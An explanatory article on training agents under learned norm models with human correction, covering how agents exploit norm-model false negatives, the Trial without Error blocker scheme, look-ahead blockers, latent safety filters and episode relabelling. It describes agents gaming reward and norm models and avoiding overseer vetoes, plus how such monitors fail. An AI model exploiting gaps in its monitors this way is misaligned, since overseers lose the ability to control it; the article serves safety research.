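# Human intervention and online correction of learned norm models during agent training

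## Learned norm models and why agents find their errors

Online correction of a learned norm model helps keep an artificial agent to rules of conduct while it is still learning its task. The agent learns by practice and receives a numerical reward for success. A second piece of software, the norm model, classifies each action as acceptable or unacceptable. People train the norm model on examples of human judgment, but no set of examples covers everything an agent might do, so some of its classifications are wrong. During the agent's training, a person called the overseer continues to judge its behaviour, and engineers refit the norm model on these new judgments. They do this because practice tends to lead an agent to the very cases the norm model gets wrong.

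### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In the standard set-up, which *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as a board position or the picture from a robot's camera, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward over time. The agent isn't told what its actions will do, so it has to try them to find out. One run through the task is an episode.

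Task reward measures only success at the task, so training makes high-reward actions more common, regardless of what a bystander would think of them. The agent must also explore by sometimes trying actions that do not currently look best, which leads it to options its designers did not anticipate.

### Adding a judge

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions. Agents can still take a forbidden action, but they are penalised for it. In the simulated communities, a programmed rule determines when sanctions apply, so they are never applied in error. Even so, learning such rules from the sanctions alone is hard. The strongest language model they tested finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. Outside a simulator there is usually no such rule to consult, so a norm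 model is needed in its place.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) built an early learned norm model in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*. It was a text classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant never does, so every line is already labelled. The classifier takes a sentence describing an action and returns one score for "normative" and one for "non-normative". It had reached up to 90% accuracy on the comic, and 83% and 85% on two other collections of text.

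The team used the classifier in three small text games, about a child getting ready for a match, a superhero stopping a bank robbery and a post-office clerk stamping forms. In the superhero game, the violent route is shorter, and an agent trained on task reward alone learned to prefer it. Two of the three agents that also used the classifier's scores kept almost entirely to the peaceful route.

The classifier's mistakes also affected the agent's behaviour. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action. With one of the three sets, the classifier misclassified some of the superhero's actions, and the agent learned a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Averaged over phrasings, "annoy teammates" scored higher as normative (0.345) than as non-normative (0.218), while "go south" scored lower as normative (0.279) than as non-normative (0.365).

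There are three usual ways to join a norm model to task reward.

- A weighted sum adds the norm score, times some weight, to the task reward. *NormGym* has this form, with a penalty for each sanction. Al Nahian and colleagues considered sums hard to tune, and in two of their variants they multiplied the task reward by the norm score instead.
- Re-ranking leaves the reward alone and adjusts the agent's preferences at the moment of choice, so that a badly scored action drops down the list. This was their third variant. In the post-office game it produced far more helpful acts than the other two, at about 40% of the best task score.
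- A hard block stops any action that the norm model flags.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested versions of all three on 25 old text adventures. They had annotated the games' source code by hand, which also gave them a nearly perfect way to judge actions, for comparison. Their block was technically a penalty on the value of any flagged action, large enough that it "effectively bans" the action. The immorality figure is the total severity of the harmful acts in an episode, each rated from 1 to 3.

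| Method | Judge | Immorality per episode | Game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | none | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Re-ranking by raw score | learned | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Penalty of 0.5 in the reward | learned | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Block | learned | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty of 0.5 in the reward | annotations | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Block | annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% |

How the moral judgments are joined to the agent matters, but their source matters more. The block removed about 96% of the immorality when it used the annotations, and 39% when it used the learned classifier, which scored 63.4% on a hard test of moral judgment. These agents completed less than 4% of a game on average across the 25 games, though they got further in some than in others, so they had encountered only a small part of the games' content overall.

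Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, moved the restriction earlier by teaching the component that proposes actions to avoid harmful ones before the agent began learning the game. They argued that penalties and re-ranking set two goals against each other in one difficult optimisation. On their own measure, harm fell from 1.48 with the Hendrycks block to 1.26, but a version that used the annotations reached 0.45, so much of the remaining harm was still due to the judge.

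Even a perfect judge would enforce a norm only as it was written. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) discusses a Pac-Man who must not eat ghosts, except that he may eat an orange one in self-defence if it is next to him. Eating ghosts earns reward, so Pac-Man gains by standing next to orange ghosts. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and the fault lies in the rule. In an exploit, by contrast, the agent breaks the norm and earns task reward for it because the norm model fails to detect the breach.

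### Evidence from reward models

Few experiments have followed norm models through long training. Researchers know far more about reward models, which learn from human judgments, usually comparisons of two behaviours, and whose scores serve as the agent's reward. Developers use them to train chatbots and, increasingly, robots.

The main weakness of both kinds of model here is that each is statistically fitted to a limited set of human judgments, and a policy then trains against its output. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score responses highly if they contained apologies. A policy trained on that score is rewarded for apologising, even though nobody wanted more apologies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which increasing the learned score reduces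 the true reward. It also describes the best-known measurement, by Gao and colleagues in 2023, in which true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. That experiment used a second, fixed model in place of human judges.

Norm models resemble reward models only in part. When a reward model is the whole training target, the policy is drawn to any behaviour it overrates. A norm model mostly rules actions out, so the incentive to exploit its errors has to come from the task reward. The agent may never use a violation that the norm model misses if it earns no extra reward. Fewer of a norm model's errors should therefore be dangerous, but the dangerous ones are those that increase the task reward. The harm can also take a different form, since overoptimising a reward model typically reduces quality gradually, whereas a single forbidden action that the norm model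 misses may do all the damage.

### A model that is right 98 times in 100

A hypothetical delivery robot can reach its destination by a permitted route, which earns a reward of 6, or by any of 100 forbidden shortcuts, which earn 10 each. A norm model checks each choice and blocks any it flags as forbidden, and a blocked attempt earns nothing. The model is 98% accurate on the shortcuts, so it blocks 98 and allows 2. Those 2 are false negatives, meaning forbidden actions that the model fails to flag.

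An agent that picks shortcuts at random gets a violation past the block in 2% of episodes, as the norm model's 98% accuracy would suggest. It earns an average of 0.2 points per episode, so shortcuts look worse than the permitted route. But a learning agent can stop picking at random. At some point it tries one of the two shortcuts the model fails to block, say number 37, and earns 10 points. Training makes it more likely to choose number 37, which earns 10 points again, and the policy settles there. The agent now breaks the norm in every episode except the few in which it is still exploring, because the model wrongly permits number 37. The model has not changed and is still 98% accurate over the full list of shortcuts.

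Heavier penalties do not help. If the designer replaces the block with a weighted sum, any penalty above 4 makes the 98 flagged shortcuts worse than the permitted route, but number 37 is never penalized because it is not flagged. Reducing the errors from two to one does not change the outcome either, because the remaining one gives the agent just as much reward.

A more accurate norm model takes agents longer to exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about a simpler procedure, which draws many candidate outputs and keeps the top scorer. The procedure's chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's initial probability and the number of draws. If the robot tries a random shortcut in one episode out of 100, it will hit an unblocked one about once in 5,000 episodes. A run of 4,000 episodes, the longest in Al Nahian and colleagues' games,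 would miss both errors about 45% of the time. A run of 100,000 would almost certainly find at least one.

The numbers are made up, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a close counterpart in robotics. They studied a reward model for task success, so this is evidence about norm models only by analogy. They trained robot policies to open the middle one of several drawers, using as reward the score that a model called Robometer gave to images of each attempt. Robometer was frozen, meaning it stayed fixed while the policy trained against it. Given one successful attempt and one failed attempt, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time, but most of the failures made no real progress and were easy to score low. When the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

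Training raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 25% of attempts. When the team used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward instead, success rose and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. Someone who checked only the reward model's overall accuracy and the robot's success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

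A second task, stacking a cube, shows when such an error matters. In one arrangement of the cubes, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In two others, the same reward model reduced them to zero. The result depended on whether the wrong stack scored higher than the correct stack it would replace, just as number 37 matters only because 10 is more than 6.

Accuracy on old data does not measure whether a learned norm model is safe to optimise against, because it averages over the cases in that data, while training steers the policy towards cases that earn high reward. Work on language models is consistent with this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and the quality of the language model trained with it. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), retraining a reward model on verified outputs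 of the policy made it better at selecting image captions, although its benchmark accuracy fell.

### The correction loop

That last result suggests where human effort should go. One label on number 37 is worth more than a thousand on shortcuts that the robot never takes. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, built this idea into the training of a real robot arm, again with a classifier of task success and not of norms. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. When the team trained the classifier once and left it alone, the arm succeeded in 0% of trials on all three tasks. They had warned of the mechanism: the policy can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data and collect a false verdict of success. Their alternative runs in a loop, which carries over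 to norm models in four steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy.
2. A person corrects what it did, for instance by marking an action as forbidden.
3. Engineers refit the model with the new judgment added to the old ones.
4. The agent trains on against the refitted model, and the cycle begins again.

With 25 to 75 human labels per run, the arm trained with this loop reached 60% success on the mug, 100% on the cloth and 0% on the book. It reached 100% on all three only when the team combined the loop with a second technique, which also used the unlabelled states the robot had visited as examples of failure.

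In the invented case, the loop works. The overseer sees the robot on shortcut 37 and marks it forbidden, and the refitted model blocks it. The agent eventually finds the other gap, the overseer marks that one too, and the permitted route now has the highest reward of the options left. Two corrections were enough only because the list of shortcuts was short, the overseer noticed both violations, and refitting did not unblock any of the other 98. A real agent has far more than 100 options, and every refit changes the policy, which changes the states and actions that come up next (distribution shift). Much also depends on how the person intervenes in the second step. They may veto an action on the spot, label the behaviour afterwards, or take over the controls. A trained classifier can later imitate the vetoes.

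## Human blocking and the classifier that takes over from it

In January 2017, Owain Evans outlined on a single slide a scheme in which a person blocks an agent's bad actions and gives it a large negative reward, while a classifier learns from these vetoes to recognise bad actions and then takes over the person's role. In *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Evans (2017) listed two problems with the scheme, efficiency and robust generalisation. Six months later, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), including Evans, built the scheme and tested it on video games in *Trial without Error*.

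The aim is for the agent to learn its task without taking a single catastrophic action, even at the very start of training. A catastrophic action is one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. For example, a self-driving car may go too slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Trial and error alone can't meet this standard, so someone has to stop catastrophic actions before the agent takes them.

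### How the scheme works

1. The overseer sees the current state and the action the agent proposes, before the action takes effect.
2. If the action is acceptable, the overseer lets it through and the agent receives its usual reward. If it is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action to the environment instead and replaces the reward with a penalty.
3. The software stores the state, the proposed action and a label recording whether the overseer blocked it.
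4. The researchers pause the game and train a neural network, the blocker, to reproduce these labels. They keep some labels back to test it.
5. Once the blocker does well on the test labels, the person retires. The blocker carries on blocking for the rest of training and never stops.

The overseer's decisions define the norm, so nobody has to write it down. An action the overseer allows yields a label, just as a blocked one does.

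The substitution prevents the harm, and the penalty gives the policy a reason not to propose the same action again. Without the penalty, a substitution could mislead the agent. If the agent proposes to fire and the overseer quietly removes the shot, nothing bad follows, and the agent's records show firing as harmless. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related warning about shields, its general term for components that modify or reject unsafe actions, that the agent should learn its estimate of future reward from the action that took effect and not only from the one it proposed.

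Ideally, the blocker would also learn which safe action the human would have chosen. Saunders and colleagues set aside that harder problem and used two simpler methods.

With fixed replacement, the person chooses in advance which action will replace a blocked one. In Pong, the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's proposed action without the shot. This is easy when a game has an obviously safe move, but many tasks don't have one. In driving, for example, braking hard is a safe default in a car park but dangerous on a motorway.

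With action pruning, the software sends nothing to the environment when an action is blocked. The agent receives its penalty and chooses again until it proposes an action the blocker accepts. The blocker never rejects the action it scores as least likely to be catastrophic, so at least one action is always available. Pruning therefore needs no list of safe moves, but if every available action is catastrophic, one of them still gets through.

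The blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A false negative, which allows a catastrophe, is much worse than a false positive, which blocks a harmless action. Saunders and colleagues therefore advised starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the task.

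The threshold was chosen using catastrophes the overseer had already seen. Suppose the lowest score among them is 0.2. Any threshold below 0.2 gives the blocker no false negatives on the collected data, but a new kind of catastrophe that scores 0.05 may still pass. A low threshold leaves some margin for catastrophes that differ slightly from the examples, but nobody can work out from the examples how wide that margin needs to be.

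### The results in Pong and Space Invaders

Losing an old video game does no real harm, so the team had to define what would count as a catastrophe. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. Saunders and Sastry oversaw the agent themselves for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. In a short published version of *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report that the labelling for Space Invaders covered about 40,000 frames in four hours.

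The Space Invaders agent starts on the left of the screen. During labelling, after the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it moved to the far side of that barrier and stayed there, where it had learned it would not be penalised. It went many episodes without passing under the other two barriers, so the overseer could not label shots at them. The team estimated that waiting for those examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the gun at the centre or right instead. They returned to the normal start once the labelling was finished.

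Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, explain why an agent might do this. They ask which policies minimize the number of stops when an overseer can only press an emergency stop. Only one policy does so if the overseer stops every action except the best one, but a great many do if the overseer stops just one bad action in one state, and plenty of them are useless. In their simulated example, the overseer stops a landing craft that descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid the stops learned to stay away from the ground. The Space Invaders agent also had a task reward, which gave it some reason to come out of its corner. But the overseer's vetoes had changed which behaviour was available to label, and that matters as much for a blocker as how the agent plays.

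With that fixed, the agents in both games caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well, whereas agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that the blocks made the games harder to learn, although blocking changes what the agent's actions do. The blocked agents improved faster than a comparison group that received penalties without blocks.

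These norms were easy to enforce, which helps explain the result of zero against ten thousand. They were easy to recognise, and breaking them earned the agents little or nothing. A Space Invaders player can benefit from shooting a slit through a barrier and firing from behind it, but the agent didn't appear to use that strategy, so losing it did no harm. In a third game, Road Runner, dying in a certain way earned extra points, and the blocker reduced the forbidden deaths but didn't eliminate them.

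The team also tested whether the Pong blocker worked on agents other than the one whose behaviour it was trained on. They attached it to agents of the same type with different networks and settings, to an agent that used a different learning algorithm, and to one they had previously trained on a version of Pong altered to reward entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

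The last of these agents was a demanding test because it started with a strong habit of doing what the blocker was meant to prevent. Even so, the blocker probably succeeded in large part because the norm is simple. Whether a paddle is about to enter a strip of the screen depends on the paddle's position and its next move. There are few ways to break such a norm, and 4.5 hours of play can cover most of them. The Pong blocker was correspondingly small, with two image-processing layers of four filters each, followed by two layers of ten units. A norm against deceiving customers, for example, could be broken in far more ways that look unlike any of the examples.

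### Why the penalised agent kept offending

If the penalty teaches the agent to avoid catastrophes, the blocker might seem necessary only at the beginning. Saunders and colleagues checked this with an agent that started in the same way, under a human who blocked every catastrophe. After that it received the penalties but nobody blocked it. In Pong they made the penalty 46 points larger than the most an agent could earn in total, so no catastrophe could ever pay for itself. (In Space Invaders their learning algorithm cut every reward to plus or minus one, which ruled out a penalty of that size, so Pong is the cleaner test.)

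Such an agent ought to offend a few times and then stop. Its rate of catastrophes did fall, but it levelled off above zero.

The cause is known as catastrophic forgetting. A neural network that keeps training adjusts to its recent experience and can lose what it learned from experience that is no longer in its training data. Once the agent reliably avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no visits to the zone and no penalties. Training continues to change the network, with no data to keep its value estimate for the zone low. Eventually the agent enters the zone again, takes the penalty and relearns to avoid it, then later forgets again. Zachary Lipton and colleagues had earlier named this the Sisyphean curse of reinforcement learning.

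To test the explanation, the team went back to the blocked agent, whose attempts at catastrophe they could count safely because the blocker stopped them all. They varied whether the agent was still learning, and whether it picked actions at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one.

| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
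|---|---|---|---|
| On | Random | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| On | Most probable | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Off | Random | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Off | Most probable | 0 | 0 |

The normal agent, in the first row, made about one attempt every 83 episodes. Removing the randomness from its choices while learning continued made it worse, which suggests that the attempts weren't just unlucky random choices of actions with a tiny probability. Turning learning off cut the rate by three quarters when choices were random, and to zero when they weren't. The first of those drops is only a little over two standard errors, so the stronger evidence that continued learning was responsible comes from the two rows without randomness, 0.079 against 0. As learning went on, the probability that the trained policy gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

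A long clean record is therefore weak evidence that a policy no longer needs its blocker, at least while the policy is still learning. Summaries of the scheme sometimes omit this point. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) says the agent learns over time to avoid the actions the human would have blocked, and elsewhere suggests lifting a shield gradually as the policy becomes safe.

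*Guided by Guardrails* (2025) offers some evidence on lifting a block gradually, from a robot-navigation task. Engineers derive its filter mathematically instead of training it on human decisions. Agents trained under the full filter learned to reach the goal but did not learn to avoid the obstacle themselves. When the filter's influence faded during training, the agent learned both, and also learned to get out after a collision. It could learn to get out only by entering the unsafe region, which is acceptable in a simulator but is what Saunders and colleagues wanted to prevent.

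The blocker doesn't forget, because nobody trains it after the handover. Freezing it protects it from the Sisyphean curse but exposes it to distribution shift, since the policy keeps changing for another 12 to 24 hours. Saunders and colleagues were aware of this and suggested bringing the human back for further rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changed, but their basic procedure had a single round. In this report's terms, the original scheme is online correction for its first 4.5 hours and a frozen norm model after that.

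### What a last-moment veto cannot prevent

A veto works only if the person has time to make it. The team could slow Pong down, but an inherently fast task, such as catching a falling object, leaves no time for a human to decide. Even when a task runs on a computer and can be slowed down, the agent may then learn too slowly for the scheme to be practical.

The second restriction is that Saunders and colleagues chose only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which one good action just beforehand can prevent. For example, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up. Losing a point in Pong is not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the loss is obvious no move can prevent it. This restriction made the overseer's job easy, because it took no skill at the game to see that the paddle was too low.

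For other harms, a blocker that judges one state and one action at a time works poorly. At the last moment every action leads to the catastrophe, and earlier, when a different action would have helped, nothing yet looks wrong. For example, a driver who is going too fast towards a bend has already made the mistake, although the car is still on the road. Pronovost and colleagues make the same distinction formally. A policy that avoids stops may have to exclude an action that would never itself trigger a stop, because that action leads to a state where a stop is inevitable.

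### Blockers that look ahead

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) deals with such harms by adding a world model, a network that learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Before the agent acts, the software uses the world model to simulate the next few steps under the current policy. The blocker scores each simulated step. If the worst score exceeds the threshold, the software blocks the real action while the harm can still be avoided.

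The software used four blockers instead of one. They started from different random weights and saw the training data in different orders, so their errors would not all be the same. The software averaged their scores over the predictions of several world models before looking for the worst step.

A planner supplied the replacement action. It generated candidate action sequences, tested and improved them in the world model, and searched for one with high task reward, low predicted danger and a good distance from recorded unsafe states. The agent carried out only the first action of the chosen sequence, then the whole check began again. The right way to avoid an obstacle depends on the agent's speed and position, so a fixed replacement action would not have been adequate.

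This arrangement also simplified the overseer's task. The overseer labelled only the obstacle itself as unsafe and didn't have to judge whether the agent was on course to hit it, because the world model predicted that. Labelling took about 3 hours for the simpler tasks and about 5 for the harder ones.

Two of the five simulated tasks show why look-ahead is useful. In both, a puck with a top speed of 0.025 must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the easy version, the puck can change speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop in one step and a look-ahead of 1 step is enough. In the hard version, it can change speed by only 0.002 per step, so stopping from top speed takes about 13 steps. If speed means distance per step, the puck travels roughly 0.15 units while stopping. Xu and colleagues used a look-ahead of 10 steps, which covers 0.25 units at top speed and so leaves room to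 brake. For the other tasks, with a jointed arm and a four-legged walker, they used 8 or 10 steps.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues ran the Saunders scheme with the same learning algorithm, blockers and planner, but without look-ahead. It succeeded with the puck that could stop instantly and failed on the other four tasks. The version with look-ahead came close to zero catastrophes in the two puck tasks and reduced them in the rest. The results were plotted as curves without totals, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. The look-ahead version also had a different form of penalty and a bonus for exploring unfamiliar but safe regions. Look-ahead is the obvious explanation for the results on the slow-braking puck, but it may not be the whole explanation for the other tasks.

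Counting catastrophes can make an agent look safer than it is. In the task where the walker had to get round an obstacle, one of the other comparison agents seemed fairly safe for much of training because it had not yet learned to walk far enough to reach the obstacle. Its count rose suddenly when it did.

Xu and colleagues set their thresholds at 0.96 for the pucks and the arm and 0.99 for the walker, far above the low setting that Saunders and colleagues recommended, perhaps partly because taking the worst of ten imagined steps gives ten chances of a false alarm. They instead kept the agent away from danger with a penalty proportional to the blockers' score. In the puck and arm tasks, the penalty became 100 times heavier once the score passed 0.92. Starting the heavy penalty at a much lower score slowed learning and did not reduce catastrophes any further. They acknowledged that settings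 like these strongly affect how well the blocker works.

They also tried to prevent forgetting. Many agents train on a replay buffer, a stored sample of past experience in which dangerous moments are rare. Xu and colleagues stored safe and unsafe experience separately and drew equally from both, so the agent kept seeing examples of danger. Even the version without look-ahead reduced catastrophes, and they credited much of that reduction to this change. But that version also had penalties and a blocker, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect.

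### Better examples for the blocker

Two years before Xu and colleagues, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) used a world model for a different purpose, to choose the agent's actions early in training. A planner searched inside the model for actions, and a person blocked the unsafe ones for up to 1,000 steps. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking. The planner's successful runs also gave the ordinary learning agent a head start. The team tested this in a small grid world with fire to avoid and in Island Navigation, where the agent must keep out of the water.

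| Agent | Catastrophes, grid world | Catastrophes, Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary, with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planner first | 49 | 100 |
| Planner first, with blocker | 7 | 22 |

In Island Navigation, the blocker helped the ordinary agent only a little but helped the agent with the planner a great deal. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because the planner produced a better spread of situations for the person to judge. With 1,000 labelled steps, a blocker trained on the planner's behaviour was 89% accurate on test data, compared with 78% for one trained on the ordinary agent's.

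Most of that advantage came from fewer false alarms. The important figure for safety is recall, the share of forbidden actions that the blocker catches. In the figures Prakash and colleagues reported for four amounts of training data, recall averages 98% for their blocker and 98.5% for the other, although they wrote that theirs had the higher average.

After 1,000 steps of labels, the planner-trained blocker had 100% recall on the test data, but the agent it guarded still ended up in the water 22 times. A small test set could explain some of this, since measured recall was 100% with 500 steps of labels and only 92% with 750. The test set may also have lacked actions that the policy later tried, as with shortcut number 37 in the delivery-robot example.

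### Filters for robots that have finished training

Roboticists have since developed the combination of classifier and world model further, mostly to guard policies that are no longer learning. Their work is therefore indirect evidence about training, but it is relevant to how well a learned blocker can anticipate harm.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They collected 1,300 recordings, 150 of which were deliberate spills, and labelled the visible failures by hand. A classifier learned from the labels to give each state *z* a score ℓ(*z*), which is negative if a failure has already happened. They then computed a second score, in essence

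*V*(*z*) = min { ℓ(*z*), max over actions of *V*(*z*′) },

where *z*′ is the next state that the world model predicts. The maximum assumes that the robot does its best from here on, and the minimum keeps a record of the worst moment along the way. If *V* is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. Xu and colleagues ask whether the current policy is heading for trouble, whereas this score measures whether any policy could still escape.

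In a simulated test with blocks that must not topple, the classifier alone detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had already fallen. The second score turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. On the real arm, the filter overrode an action when the predicted score fell too low. This reduced the number of runs in which a badly trained policy spilled sweets from 11 in 15 to 4 in 15, and three of those four runs spilled a single sweet. The filter worked with bags of a different colour but failed with stiffer bags from another brand, probably because the world model's training data included no bags that moved in that way.

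The 150 deliberate spills are the kind of real failure that the original scheme was meant to avoid. A world model can be used to flag only outcomes it can predict, so somebody has to produce some real failures to train it, which is harmless when the failures are spilled sweets.

A world model can also wrongly predict that an unsafe action will turn out safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a simulated car driving into a forbidden area that was missing from the training data. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. They therefore train several predictors, and their filter treats a situation as unsafe when the predictions of what comes next differ too much. When a simulated arm had to pull a block out of a stack, 41% of runs failed with no filter, 30% with the earlier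 filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter also overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the earlier one, and left 8% of runs unfinished instead of 1%.

Seo and colleagues set the limit on disagreement statistically, which improves on adjusting a threshold by hand. They measured disagreement on familiar recordings kept out of training, and set the limit so that only a small, chosen share would exceed it. In a simulated driving task, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of unsafe states, but raising the limit by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. The procedure guarantees only a low rate of false alarms in familiar situations. It does not limit false negatives, and Seo and colleagues say they cannot promise zero failures. *When World Models Lie* (2026) makes the filter more cautious when the world model's recent predictions have turned out wrong.

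Changing the threshold cannot fix every error. These filters work on a compressed description of the camera image, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can end up with the same description. The filter must then treat them alike, so it cannot refuse the unsafe action without refusing the safe one too. Of the three designs the paper compares, the one with a separate network to describe what was relevant to safety refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

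Software agents built on language models now have blockers too. *StepSafe* (2026) presents a monitor that decides, before each proposed action runs, whether the agent may continue. Its training data mark the steps at which intervention becomes justified, because a label on the whole run would show that something went wrong but not when to intervene. An overseer's live vetoes record that timing automatically, but the data for *StepSafe* came from automated attempts to provoke violations.

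Most of these systems need new labels and more training when the norm changes. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that a person can redirect while the robot is running. The person supplies an image of a situation to avoid, and the filter treats any sufficiently similar state as forbidden.

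## Relabelling, takeovers and stated reasons as forms of correction

A veto gives the norm model only a yes or no about one action, and the overseer has to supply it in real time. An overseer can also correct an agent by judging recordings of its behaviour afterwards, by taking control and showing what it should have done, or by naming the obligation it broke and the reason for it. These corrections carry different information, and the agent can exploit them in different ways.

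### Judging episodes afterwards

Relabelling means the overseer does not have to keep up with the agent. The agent finishes a batch of episodes, a person judges some of them, and the software refits the norm model before the next batch. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces an algorithm that works this way, called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback. Its norm model is a learned cost function, which assigns 0 to an action that is acceptable in a given state and 1 to an action that is not. The policy learns to earn as much task reward as it can while keeping its total cost below a limit that the designers set. To do this, training combines reward and cost in a weighted sum and adjusts the weight automatically, raising the weight on cost while the agent exceeds the limit.

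The software cuts each episode into segments. The evaluator watches the whole episode and rejects any segment in which something unacceptable happens. A segment can be as short as one step or as long as the episode. Longer segments need fewer labels, but a rejection doesn't show which of perhaps 500 steps was unacceptable.

The obvious way to fit the model is to let it give each step *t* a probability *p*ₜ of being acceptable. A segment is acceptable only if all its steps are, so its probability is the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ. Over a long segment this product collapses towards zero (0.98 multiplied by itself 500 times is about 0.00004). When Chirra and colleagues tried to train on it, the gradients, which are the signals that adjust the network, soon vanished or exploded. They therefore gave every step the label of its segment and minimised

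*L* = −Σ [ *y* log *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₜ) ],

where the sum runs over all labelled steps, and *y* is 1 if the evaluator accepted the segment and 0 if not. This is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier. They proved that it is never smaller than the loss it replaces, so a low value guarantees a low value of the original too.

Many of these labels are wrong, because most steps in a bad episode are harmless. But the only errors are harmless steps labelled as forbidden, since a forbidden step never occurs in an accepted segment. With enough data, the fitted probability for a step is the share of its appearances that fall in accepted segments, and the model flags the step if that share is below one half. Suppose that waiting at a red light appears in 30 accepted segments and 10 rejected ones. Its share is 0.75, so the model doesn't flag it. Suppose also that driving close behind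 another car is permitted, but appears in 5 accepted segments and 20 rejected ones because it often precedes a crash. Its share is 0.2, so the model wrongly flags it. The crash itself has a share of 0. The model therefore overestimates the total cost, so a policy that keeps the estimated cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it.

The proof assumes that the feedback has covered every action in every state. This assumption fails while the agent is still exploring, and the false negatives that matter are likely to be among the state-action pairs the feedback has not covered.

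To reach that part, the algorithm sends the evaluator only novel episodes. It reduces each state to a short binary code, so that similar states tend to share a code. A state is novel if its code has not appeared in any episode already shown to the evaluator, and an episode is novel if it contains at least *e* novel states, where the designers choose *e*. The designers don't have to fix the number of questions in advance, and questions become rarer as the policy settles into familiar behaviour. In one comparison, this rule used about 1,950 episodes and produced better policies than other selection rules with a budget of 2,000.

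The table gives results for five of the eleven standard tasks. "True costs" means the best run of an agent that had access to the real cost function, while the figures for learned costs are averages over six runs.

| Task and norm | Episodes judged | Labels per episode | Return, learned / true costs | Violations, learned / true costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle: stay between two lines | 890 | 1 | 36.4 / 45.3 | 1.9% / 0.4% of steps |
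| Half Cheetah: obey a speed limit | 4,113 | 1 | 2,113 / 2,787 | 0.06% / 0.42% of steps |
| Walker2d: obey a speed limit | 4,170 | 1 | 2,783 / 2,947 | 0.05% / 0.16% of steps |
| Point Goal: avoid obstacles | 7,892 | 1,000 | 24.7 / 26.2 | 35.1 / 34.2 per episode (limit 40) |
| Car Goal: avoid obstacles | 3,867 | 1,000 | 24.3 / 27.4 | 41.3 / 41.7 per episode (limit 40) |

These are good results for a norm model that started with no data. But the evaluator was a script with access to the true costs, so its feedback was free of mistakes and fatigue. Chirra and colleagues list tests with real people as future work.

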